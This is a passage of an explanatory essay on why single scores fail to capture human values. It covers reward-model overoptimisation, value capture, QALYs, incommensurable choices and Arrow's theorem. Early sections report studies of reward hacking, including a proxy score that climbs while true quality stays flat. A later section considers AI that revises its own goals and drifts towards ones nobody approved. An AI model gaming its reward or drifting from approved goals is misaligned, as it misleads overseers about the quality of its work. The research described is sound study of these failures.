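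| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

C scores highest because 40 per cent of the score depends on a feature unrelated to quality, and C has a lot of it. In ordinary use the reward model looks helpful because it ranks A above B and C rarely appears.

Best-of-n sampling, a common way to use a reward model, generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Average quality is 0.74 with a single answer. It rises to 0.84 with the best of four, because the four answers usually include A, which scores higher than B. It falls to 0.47 with the best of 100, because the 100 answers include C 87 per cent of the time, and C scores higher than both A and B.

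Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (internal settings), which they called the gold standard. They used it to judge 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of those judgements. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results against the gold standard.

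The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gain followed the formula

R = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of how far the answers have moved from what the language model would originally have produced. The constant α gives the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how fast errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The gain from reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with βd replaced by β log d.

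Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons reached higher peak gold scores, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Developers often penalise a system for moving too far from its original behaviour. In this experiment the penalty only had the same effect as stopping early, and did not raise the gold score at any given distance from that behaviour. Gao and colleagues point out that the regressional variant with normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, because under that variant the score would have kept rising.

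*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a mathematical reason for the curve's shape. Under fairly mild conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation against the proxy increases. More optimisation therefore always helps, always hurts, or helps up to a threshold and hurts beyond it.

More data raises the limit slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise that gain by about 41 per cent. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when the judgements contained no random errors, and about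 95 or 96 per cent when they did. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

The gold standard was again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters. Both experiments measured how far one model's judgements drifted from another's, so human judgements might diverge from the proxy's earlier or later than the gold model's did. Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences as future work.

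Other recent studies show what particular reward models get wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that one model learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal-reasoning model with a proxy that rewarded surface features of the text. The proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. This proxy was likely to fail because it had so little to do with correctness, but the run shows how much a score can rise without any improvement in what it was meant to measure.

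In *CriticHack* (2026), researchers trained simulated robots with a visual reward model. The robots succeeded at their tasks more often, but one kind of failure also became more common. Gao and colleagues' method would miss this loss because it looks for a fall in overall quality.

### When people adopt the measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the objective, but this requires people who still care about the parks and libraries it leaves out. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that measures can erode that care. In *Value Capture* (2024), he describes people with rich and subtle values who enter a setting that offers simplified versions of those values, usually as numbers, and then let these take over their reasoning. Someone might buy a fitness tracker to become healthier and end up caring about their step count. Nguyen's other examples include students' grades, scholars'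 citation counts and likes on social media.

Value capture differs from responding to incentives. A teacher might drill her class for an exam because her pay depends on it, even though she thinks the drilling wastes their time. She still has her own values and would welcome a better measure. A teacher whose values have been captured believes that good teaching consists of producing high marks, so she no longer sees any need for a better measure.

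Nguyen thinks numbers have this power because they are clear and make choices easy to justify to other people. Institutions design them to compare places, as with the ministry's count of displaced households, not to suit one person's life. He compares adopting such a measure to buying clothes off the rack. He thinks the main loss is that people stop adjusting their values in light of their own experience.

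His evidence is mostly familiar examples, along with sociological research. The most substantial is Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland's study of American law school rankings. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, and schools could pursue different missions. Afterwards, many applicants assumed that the best school was the highest-ranked one that would admit them.

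This evidence fits value capture, but it also fits a less troubling explanation. Applicants may follow the ranking because employers do, without believing that it measures what matters. Evidence that people usually drop a measure once it stops bringing them rewards would count against Nguyen, as would evidence that long-term users of fitness trackers happily miss their target to sit with a sick friend. A good test would be to ask people what they value about exercise, give trackers to a random half of them, and take the trackers away a year later. Nguyen's argument is philosophical and does not rest on such an experiment.

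His argument also depends on people having had a richer value to begin with. Someone who had never thought about exercise may gain a value from the tracker without losing one.

### Sixty values in moral advice

People now ask chatbots for moral advice, so if the models rely on few values, many people could receive narrow advice. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' judgements with those of users of a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers say whether they were in the wrong. One poster, for example, could afford to help pay for his brother's graduate degree but had two children of his own.

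A language model rewrote the posts so that other models would be less likely to recognise them, and the researchers kept only the 7.2 per cent that no longer resembled the forum. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, each with a written reason. For every dilemma, Russo and colleagues asked ten models for as many judgements as people had given, then compared how often people and models found the behaviour acceptable.

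Even the best models often gave one dominant verdict on questions that divided people. On average, the best individual models differed from people by 25 percentage points, and a panel that pooled several models differed by 22. The models matched people well where at least nine in ten agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the difference was about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel. If half the people approve of something, a 34-point difference means that a model approves of it either 84 or 16 per cent of the time.

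To compare the reasons, the researchers extracted 3,783 expressions of value and grouped them into 60 values. Software made the first groups, which five people then corrected. The ten values the models used most made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, against 35.2 per cent for people's top ten. The two lists shared nine values. Autonomy came first on both, but it made up 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and only 5.5 per cent of people's.

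Part of this difference may come from comparing a crowd with an individual. The human reasons came from many strangers, and one person asked the same question 30 times would probably also repeat a few favourite values. Pooling several models is a fairer comparison, but a large gap in the judgements remained. The forum attracts English speakers who like to discuss their private lives online, so its users do not represent people in general.

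The study can't show why the models used so few values. Possible causes include over-optimised reward models, the text the models learned from, and the wording of the questions. Researchers would have to compare the same model before and after each stage of training to separate these causes.

Russo and colleagues tested a change in the prompt. They calculated how often people mention each value when discussing a given topic, drew sets of values at random in those proportions, and told the model to use them. The average difference from people's judgements fell from 22 points to 8, and on the most divisive dilemmas from 31 to 5. The top ten values' share of mentions fell to 51.3 per cent. On 300 new dilemmas, the difference fell from 24 points to 11. The models could evidently use many more values than they normally did.

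The improvement disappeared when the method used six broad moral categories from psychology, such as care, fairness and loyalty, instead of the 60 values. This is fairly direct evidence that merging values can discard information that helps predict people's judgements, although a language model did some of the merging and may have done it badly.

A wider range of values makes less difference to people who want advice. When 100 people compared ordinary answers with answers that combined several sets of values, they preferred the combined answers only 51.6 per cent of the time. They rated the combined answers as more pluralistic, and about as clear and useful.

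### The quality-adjusted life year

The best defence of simple measures is that the alternative is often worse. A health service with a fixed budget has to turn down some treatments. Without a common measure, it may turn some down because no well-known charity supports their patients, and nobody will be able to check whether it treated similar cases alike.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) evaluates new medicines for the health service in England. It measures their benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. One year in full health counts as 1 QALY and being dead counts as 0. Suppose patients with a disease now live for four years at a quality of 0.5 (2 QALYs), and a new drug would give them six years at 0.7 (4.2 QALYs), a gain of 2.2 QALYs. If the drug costs £55,000 more per patient than the current treatment, it costs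 £25,000 per QALY gained.

The quality figures come from the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire covering mobility, self-care, everyday activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five answers for each, which makes 3,125 possible states of health. A "value set", based on surveys of the public, converts each state into a single number. The values NICE used for many years came from data collected in the early 1990s. NICE (2026) held a public consultation in April and May on replacing them with more recent ones, and published estimates of how the change would affect its decisions and health inequalities.

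The QALY lets the health service compare a cancer drug with a hip replacement by the same rule. It also makes the disputed choices visible, because anyone can look up the quality figures and the price the service will pay for a QALY. The residents could not look up the equivalent choices in a reward model.

On the government's instructions, NICE (2026) raised that price, its standard threshold, in April from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. It expects to approve three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines a year, and says it is right for the government to decide how much to spend on health and medicines.

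The health economist Rhiannon Tudor Edwards opposed the increase before it took effect. In *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision* (2026), she objects that ministers agreed to it under trade pressure from the United States. She says the agreement will cost about £3 billion, largely in higher prices for branded medicines. She also cites a York University estimate that the same sum spent on prevention could produce 618,000 QALYs, about three times as many as treatment would.

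The drug in the example provides 2.2 QALYs, which justified an extra cost of up to £66,000 at the old upper limit and justifies up to £77,000 at the new one. The manufacturer could therefore charge £11,000 more for the same benefit. Edwards could make her case in QALYs because the service uses one measure for everything. A reader who gives prevention less weight than she does can see which figure to dispute.

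### The objection from disability

The QALY's most serious critics say it discriminates against disabled people. Suppose two people need a treatment that would give each of them ten more years of life, one in full health and the other with a disability that the questionnaire scores at 0.7. The treatment produces 10 QALYs for the first person and 7 for the second. At £35,000 per QALY, it is worth up to £350,000 for the first and £245,000 for the second. In 1987 the philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because people who have already been unfortunate get a lower priority for treatment.

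Critics also question quality figures such as the 0.7, because they come from the public, most of whom have never lived with the condition. In *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger reported that more than half of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed described their quality of life as good or excellent. In 1992 the US government rejected Oregon's plan to rank publicly funded treatments, partly because it thought a survey used in the ranking undervalued life with a disability.

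Defenders reply that NICE evaluates a treatment for everyone with a given disease and does not choose between individual patients. A wheelchair user with cancer gets the same drug as anyone else with that cancer. This answers the objection for most medicines, but not when the disease itself causes the disability, because a drug that extends those patients' lives without improving their quality of life still produces fewer QALYs for each extra year. NICE partly compensates by giving more weight to benefits for people with the most severe conditions.

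Another reply is that disabled people would lose something without the lower figure, because it gives the health service a reason to pay for treating the disability. If a year with the disability counted as 1, a treatment that removed the disability would add no QALYs. At 0.7, the same treatment adds 3 QALYs over ten years. A single figure can't be used both to value everyone's extra years equally and to count the benefit of relieving a disability.

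The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which evaluates medicines in the United States, therefore also reports a second measure. It counts every year of added life equally, whatever the patient's health, and counts improvements in quality of life only for the years the patient would have lived anyway. On this measure, a drug that gives people ten extra years in severe pain scores the same as one that gives them ten extra years in good health.

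## Choices with no correct weighting

Some philosophers think that certain conflicts between values have no correct weighting, even for one person who knows all the relevant facts. If they are right, no optimiser, however powerful, can find one. People who argue about whether a year with a disability should count as 0.7 or 0.9 of a year in full health usually assume that one figure is nearer the truth, but this may be a conflict of that kind.

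The standard example comes from the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, one of his students had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother, who had already lost one son to the war. The student knew roughly what he could contribute to the fighting and how miserable his mother would be without him, but neither option seemed better. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, argue that further study or expert advice would not settle whether patriotic duties matter more than duties to a parent.

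Perhaps the two options were equally good, and he could have tossed a coin. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to rule this out.

### The small-improvement argument

Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, applies the argument to someone choosing between a job as a musician and a job as an accountant. She cares about artistic pleasure and financial security, and nothing else. The argument has three premises:

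1. The accounting job is neither better nor worse than the music job.
2. The accounting job with an extra $500 a year is better than the same job without it.
3. The accounting job with the extra $500 is still not better than the music job.

Suppose the two original jobs were equally good. Anything better than the accounting job would then also be better than the music job, so the extra $500 would make accounting the better choice. This contradicts premise 3, so the jobs are not equally good. Premise 1 rules out either being better, so they are incommensurable.

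Premise 2 is hard to dispute if money matters to her. Premises 1 and 3 rest on her own judgement, which may change with the sum involved. An extra $200,000 might well decide the matter, but the argument works if even one improvement is too small to decide it.

In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) uses "incommensurable" differently, for things with no common unit of measurement. She points out that the lack of a unit doesn't make a choice hard. There is no common unit for a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement, but everyone knows which contributes more to a person's life.

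The same test applies to the town's road. Suppose a resident can't say whether saving £18 million is better or worse than sparing 60 homes, and would be just as torn if the saving were £18.1 million. Then she does not regard the plans as equally good, so £300,000 per household is not her exchange rate. No other rate fits either, because a lower one would lead her to favour demolition when the saving is £18 million, and a higher one would lead her to oppose it. Her preferences therefore violate completeness, one of the axioms that a single score requires.

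### Ignorance and vagueness

The argument leaves open why the choice has this structure. One possibility is that one job is better and the person can't tell which. Someone holding two heavy jars of coins may not know which weighs more, and adding one coin to the left jar won't help. But either one jar is heavier or they weigh the same. On this view, anyone who accepts premises 1 and 3 is confusing "not better" with "not known to be better".

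This explanation is called epistemicism, a name it shares with a theory about vague words. According to that theory, a heap begins at an exact number of grains, although nobody knows the number. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) see an affinity between this outlook and preference learning, in which a machine infers what people value from their choices. If the woman's true exchange rate exists, more data might reveal it.

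According to Wang, only a minority of philosophers accept epistemicism about hard choices. Chang argues against it in *Hard Choices* with the example of a person who has tasted a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and who is the authority on which she enjoys more. She may find neither tastier, even after adding whipped cream that definitely improves the pie. She seems to have no further facts to learn. Chang adds that we can rely on our judgements without knowing that they are correct, just as someone who is almost sure she switched off the kitchen lights doesn't go home to check.

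An epistemicist can answer that people may be poor judges of very different pleasures, even their own. If ignorance makes the career choice hard, someone who tries each job for a year should afterwards need a smaller pay rise to decide between them. If she needs just as large a rise however much she learns, ignorance becomes a less convincing explanation, though some fact might still be hidden from her.

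The philosopher John Broome thinks these cases involve vagueness. A man with very little hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and counting his hairs more carefully won't settle the question. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether the music job is better than the accounting job. A designer could then draw a boundary anywhere within the unclear range, much as legislators pick an exact age for adulthood. Chang objects that this makes hard choices too easy, because the student could settle his choice by sharpening the word "better" however he liked. A defender of Broome can reply that the choice was agonising because so much depended on it, and that the agony doesn't make either option wrong.

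### Parity and permissible rankings

Chang's explanation is that two things can compare in a fourth way besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she calls being "on a par". In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, she says that ethics, law and economics all wrongly assume that values compare the way lengths do. If two planks differ in length, one must be longer. But the sorbet and the pie differ in the kind of pleasure they give as well as the amount, and she thinks such a difference can be substantial without favouring either. Options on a par are still comparable, because a generous slice of pie is better than a thimbleful of sorbet.

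Chang says that when options are on a par, the reasons the world supplies don't settle the choice, but a person can create a new reason by committing to one option. If the student commits himself to his mother, he gains a new reason to stay. Critics can agree that the desserts differ in kind but ask why this is a fourth way of comparing them rather than a failure to compare them. Chang answers that people do rationally choose careers and places to live, which she thinks would be impossible if the options could not be compared at all.

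Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, compare options using a set of permissible rankings. A reasonable person could give financial security somewhat more or less weight than artistic pleasure, and each acceptable set of weights produces a permissible ranking of the options. One option is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher. Two options are equally good if every permissible ranking ranks them equally. They are incommensurable if the rankings disagree.

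This also allows for degrees between having no answer and having a clear one. Hájek and Rabinowicz ask whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, and find no answer. Replacing Bach with Chopin, then Schumann and finally Salieri makes it steadily easier to choose Einstein. Hájek and Rabinowicz call one option "almost better" than another if nearly all permissible rankings put it higher.

Hájek and Rabinowicz developed this idea for a puzzle about populations. Starting with many people who have excellent lives, one can repeatedly make lives slightly worse and the population much larger. If each step is an improvement, a vast population with lives barely worth living ends up better than the original one. Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that some steps are only almost improvements, and a chain of those can lead to something worse. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the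 sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call this an advance but argue that avoiding the unwelcome conclusion this way has serious drawbacks.

Permissible rankings are more practical for a machine than parity, because a program can check whether a given set of rankings agree but can't calculate whether two options differ in value by some amount without either being better.

### An objection from coin tosses

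*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) presents a puzzle for anyone who believes in incommensurable outcomes. Suppose Ivy and Jack will each become an accountant or a musician, and the two careers are incommensurable for both of them. A coin toss will decide their careers, and it can be set up in one of two ways.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matching careers | Both are accountants, and Ivy earns an extra $500 | Both are musicians |
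| Different careers | Ivy is an accountant and Jack is a musician | Ivy is a musician and Jack is an accountant |

Both tosses give each of them an even chance of either career. The toss for matching careers also gives Ivy a chance of an extra $500 without making Jack worse off, so it seems better. But none of its results is better than any result of the other toss, because in every comparison one of the two people has a different career. It is strange that a gamble could be better when it can't lead to a better result.

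Keeping incommensurability means rejecting either the judgement that the matching toss is better or the principle that a better gamble must have some better possible result. Permissible rankings give a reason to reject the principle. Suppose each ranking orders results by Ivy's and Jack's total welfare, and gambles by the average of those totals. The matching toss is then better on every ranking because of the $500. Two musicians are better than one of each on a ranking that favours music, and two accountants are better on a ranking that favours accounting. The matching toss therefore has a better possible result on each ranking, but not the same result on all of them.

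### Why optimisers miss these choices

Wang argues that today's AI agents, which are designed as optimisers, cannot identify incommensurable options. A weighted sum gives each option a number, so one option must score higher or the two must tie. If two incommensurable jobs tie, adding $500 to one breaks the tie, as it would if the jobs were equally good. The method therefore treats them as equal when they are not.

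The Pareto frontier, which keeps every option that no other option beats on every measure, doesn't help either. Wang compares a basket of three apples and four oranges with a basket of one apple and seven oranges. Both are on the frontier because each contains more of one fruit. One shopper may be exactly indifferent between them, so that adding a fourth apple to the first basket would make them choose it. Another may be torn, and still be torn after a fourth apple is added. A third may prefer the first basket from the start. The frontier contains the same two baskets in all these cases, with or without the extra apple.

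Measures of a program's confidence have a similar weakness. A program might give two options a 50 per cent chance each because it lacks information or because it scores them equally. The even split doesn't show which, and it doesn't show that the options are incommensurable.

### Blockage, distrust and unreliable data

Wang thinks this failure has three consequences for aligning AI systems with human values. One is blockage. Developers who want a system to respect both efficiency and fairness usually have to specify how much each counts, but there may be no correct answer. This problem is different from disagreement between people. Even if all the experts were certain that several weightings are acceptable and none is uniquely right, the system would still produce a definite ranking.

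Blockage affects most theories that recognise several values, but not theories that recognise only one value or rank their values in a strict order. Developers can still build a working system by picking one of the acceptable weightings, but they can't claim that its answer is the only right one. This limitation matters more when the system allocates livers for transplant than when it helps someone choose a holiday.

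Wang expects another consequence to be that people will distrust a machine that makes every choice without difficulty, just as we would suspect that something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had chosen at once and with ease. This is the weakest of the three points because it rests on a thought experiment about a person. People may not expect a machine to hesitate, and may judge it by its record on choices they can check.

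Data about people's choices also become unreliable. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it after long thought. The booking record is the same in all three cases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers generally collect preference data by forcing people to choose, without letting them say that two options are incomparable. If the choices split evenly, a reward model gives the two cities equal scores, and then predicts that most people will choose Lisbon if it becomes slightly cheaper.

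Wang doubts that most people can distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, so adding "incommensurable" to the possible answers might not help much. Developers could instead ask about the two cities, then ask again with a small discount on Lisbon. People could answer both questions without philosophical training. But someone who knew too little about the cities might give the same answers, so developers would also have to check whether more information changed them.

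### Several scoring models that must agree

Wang's suggested remedy uses the permissible rankings of Hájek and Rabinowicz. The system has several scoring models, each with a different acceptable set of weights. If the same option scores highest in every model, the system chooses it. Otherwise, it marks the choice as hard.

For example, suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cost (a higher score means a cheaper trip) and 5 for beauty, while Barcelona scores 5 for cost and 8 for beauty. Any weight on cost between 0.4 and 0.6 is acceptable, and beauty gets the rest. The table shows the totals for three models and what happens if Lisbon becomes cheaper.

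| Weight on cost | Barcelona | Lisbon, cost score 8 | Lisbon, cost score 8.3 | Lisbon, cost score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 6.32 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.65 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.98 | 8.0 |

A system with only the middle model would rate the cities equal at first and choose Lisbon after the small price cut. With all three models, the system marks the choice as hard both times, as the small-improvement argument requires. At a cost score of 10, Lisbon ranks first in every model. The model with a cost weight of 0.4 is the last to switch, when Lisbon's cost score passes 9.5.

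The system could also report how close the models are to agreement. If many models have weights spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, half rank Lisbon higher when its cost score is 8, about 62 per cent do when it is 8.3, and about 97 per cent do when it is 9.4, at which point Lisbon is almost better.

Suppose the resident torn over the road considers any charge from £200,000 to £500,000 per displaced household reasonable. The demolition then counts as a loss of £12 million to £30 million. A saving of £18 million falls inside that range, so the choice is hard. If the saving were £10 million, every charge she considers reasonable would favour sparing the homes. A computer could settle many such plans for her without an exact charge per household and leave her only the difficult ones.

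Somebody still has to choose the range. If the acceptable weights ran from 0.45 to 0.55, every model would rank Lisbon higher once its cost score passed about 8.7, instead of 9.5. The ends of the range are as precise as the single weight they replace, and may be as hard to justify. The method also can't rank two cities as equal if their scores differ, because no two different pairs of scores give the same totals at every weight, so it would misdescribe a traveller who is indifferent between them.

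Wang distinguishes the remedy from robust optimisation, which assumes that one correct but unknown weight exists. An engineer who made that assumption might run the same calculation, and disagreement between the models does not show whether the assumption is true. That depends on why the designers considered each weight acceptable. Wang offers the remedy as a concept, leaves others to assess whether it is technically feasible, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

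### What to do with a hard choice

After a system has marked a choice as hard, it can ask a person, pick at random, or try to resolve the choice itself. Wang uses "resolve" to mean coming to prefer one option through deliberation. Deciding to fight after long thought would have changed what mattered most to the student, but a coin toss could have sent him to the same army without that change.

Wang argues that AI agents can't resolve choices in this sense, because they can't revise their own objectives as people do. Some programs adjust their rewards as they learn, but they do so by procedures that people designed for human purposes. Wang presents this as the current state of technology, not as proof that machines can never do it. Wang grants that upbringing and culture shape people's goals too, but replies that when people revise their goals, they do not usually serve a designer's purposes.

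It is unclear whether anyone should want a machine that can change its priorities in hard choices. Such a system might drift towards goals nobody approved, and people would find its decisions harder to interpret. Some choices between values may also belong to the people who have to live with the results. But Wang thinks a machine could be accountable for a decision only if it had resolved the choice rather than left it to chance.

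Chang wants people to make these choices, and in *Human in the Loop!* she proposes building machines that recognise when options are on a par and then wait for human input. She thinks a coin toss is acceptable when people are uncertain, when options are incomparable or when a concept is vague, but never when options are on a par. Wang disagrees and sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona.

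Kozlovski also argues for asking people because choosing between music and accounting is partly a way of deciding what kind of person to be, and someone who lets a machine choose gives up that opportunity. This is persuasive for careers, but less so when someone makes a hard choice on behalf of others, since a hospital manager isn't shaping her own life when she allocates a liver.

Chang leads a project at Oxford to turn the proposal into software. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a recruitment system that would alert the hiring committee when candidates were on a par. The committee would decide which values mattered most for the job, and its decision would adjust the algorithm for the future. The team is also developing an app in which a language model helps people through personal choices. The project was due to last one year and use simplified "toy" models, so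 it could show that the approach is workable but not how well it would perform in a real company.

### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and uses Chang's theory to argue that there are choices AI cannot resolve and should not try to. Machine learning needs an objective function, but options on a par cannot each be given a single score. More data about behaviour will not help, because people create some of their reasons as they choose, and a machine can't learn those beforehand.

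Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for 80 jobs, and 50 of the women and 30 of the men are qualified. If the company hires everyone who is qualified, it gives qualified women and men the same chance, but hires more women than men. If it hires 40 of each, women and men have the same chance overall, but it rejects ten qualified women and hires ten unqualified men. Researchers have proposed more than 20 definitions of fairness for algorithms, and several of them conflict in this way. Goodman concludes that some definitions are on a par and that people must commit to one before they can build it into a system.

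The company can't satisfy both definitions, but one may still be better for filling these jobs, so the conflict doesn't show that they are on a par. To establish parity, Goodman would also have to show that neither definition is better and that slightly improving one wouldn't make it better than the other.

Goodman is right that one number can't represent a choice of this kind, but Wang's remedy also narrows the limit. A system can use several scoring models and mark the choices on which they disagree, though it still can't make the commitment. Some of Goodman's later work fits this narrower claim. According to Oxford's Faculty of Law, he leads an early-stage project to develop algorithms that would help senior military commanders recognise and work through hard choices.

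Wang accepts much of what Chang and Goodman conclude but criticises their arguments. Wang says that neither makes clear which kinds of AI they mean. Goodman discusses only two kinds of machine learning and wrote before the launch of ChatGPT. Wang also objects that neither explains what goes wrong if a machine can't recognise hard choices. Wang's own answer is blockage, distrust and unreliable data.

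Another criticism is that Chang defines hard choices by the reasons people have, while machines don't respond to reasons. A human driver and a driverless car may both choose a slower route over one with a 50 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, but in Wang's view only the driver does it for a reason. Chang could answer that her machines only need to detect choices that are hard for the people they serve, and don't need reasons of their own to do that.

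### Older software, fast decisions and chatbots

Banks have used algorithms for years to decide who gets a mortgage, and few people have demanded that the software mark hard choices. Wang accepts that demanding this of AI would be a double standard if the only complaint were that machines differ from people. But a mortgage program does one job under fairly close supervision, while developers often design AI systems to be more general and to work with less oversight, so these systems are more likely to run into conflicts nobody has considered. One could also conclude that the older programs should have marked hard choices. Their long use shows that banks found them convenient, but it doesn't show that the programs treated borderline applicants well.

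Speed is a more serious difficulty. A driverless car can't wait for instructions while it overtakes a cyclist, and handing control to a passenger at that moment would be dangerous. Wang therefore recommends concentrating on slow or rare decisions. People already set the rules for fast decisions in advance, and the car could record when its scoring models disagreed so that engineers could review the rules later. Too many slow decisions can also cause problems. A hiring committee that received hundreds of alerts a day would soon approve whatever the system listed first.

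A different objection is that chatbots based on language models can already identify a choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that a chatbot advising on Lisbon and Barcelona is not choosing a holiday. It has no money to save and no interest in architecture, and it produces its advice by predicting text. This matters to whether the model deliberates, but a traveller who only wants to be warned that a choice is hard has more reason to care whether the warning is accurate.

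In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether models can tell when information about preferences determines an answer. Some of the problems involved incomplete preferences, and others had no solution that met the required conditions. State-of-the-art models systematically failed to distinguish the determined cases from the undetermined ones, even when they only had to check an answer. These were formal problems, so the result may not carry over to advice about careers.

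A better test for career advice would be to ask a chatbot about the two jobs, then ask again with $500 added to the accountant's salary, and again with $200,000 added. A reliable adviser should call the choice hard in the first two cases and, for most people, easy in the third. Researchers could compare the chatbot's answers with those of people who had thought carefully about the same jobs. A chatbot might pass by imitating how people usually answer, which Wang considers very different from weighing the options. It could still help someone judge which decisions to make herself.

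## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

Sartre's student had to decide only for himself, but a town has to make one decision for thousands of people who disagree. Even if each person's views are consistent, the town as a whole may have no consistent preference for a machine to compute from them.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

Suppose the town can build its road through the old neighbourhood, build it around the neighbourhood, or build no road. Kate wants a road, preferably a cheap one. Leo cares most about sparing the homes, but would also like a road. Mina wants the town to spend as little as possible.

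| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | Through | Around | No road |
| Leo | Around | No road | Through |
| Mina | No road | Through | Around |

Kate and Mina prefer the road through the neighbourhood to the road around it. Kate and Leo prefer the road around it to no road. Leo and Mina prefer no road to the road through the neighbourhood. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785.

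No objective function can represent these majorities, because each option would need a higher score than the one it beats, which is impossible when the majorities form a circle. Voting in stages hides the problem. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule cannot remove every difficulty of this kind. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group, and he set four conditions:

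- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and transitive, so it compares every pair of options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. This condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow's theorem is that, with at least three options and a finite number of people, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. A dictatorship here means that whenever one particular person prefers one option to another, the group does too, whatever everyone else thinks. With only two options, a majority vote meets all the conditions without a dictator.

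More computing power can't help, because the theorem covers every possible rule. But a rule may still work on some sets of ballots, and designers can avoid dictatorship by giving up one of the theorem's other conditions.

| Way out | What it gives up | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Give points for each place in a person's ranking | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A losing option can change the winner |
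| Use majority votes only where views fall along one line, such as from low to high spending | Working for every combination of rankings | Many disputes have more than one dimension |
| Rank one option above another only if everyone agrees | Completeness | Anyone can block a comparison |
| Accept whatever the majority prefers in each pair | Transitivity | Cycles can leave no winner |
| Ask how strongly people feel, as Harsanyi's weighted sum requires | The restriction to rankings | Somebody must compare one person's strength of feeling with another's |

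Most voting rules violate independence. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z, to show how much such rules can differ.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

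The Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Z wins with 25 points, ahead of Y with 24 and X with 20. Instant run-off removes the option with the fewest first places, which is Z, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a cycle, so ranked pairs drops the narrowest one, X's single-vote win over Y, which makes Y the winner. Each option wins under one reasonable rule, and the ballots don't determine which rule the group should have used.

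### Pooled comparisons as a hidden vote

Chatbot developers already combine people's judgements when they train a reward model on comparisons from many raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's data, such as who the rater is. They proved that, when there is hidden context, the usual training method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers picked uniformly at random, and a model that can give each answer any score.

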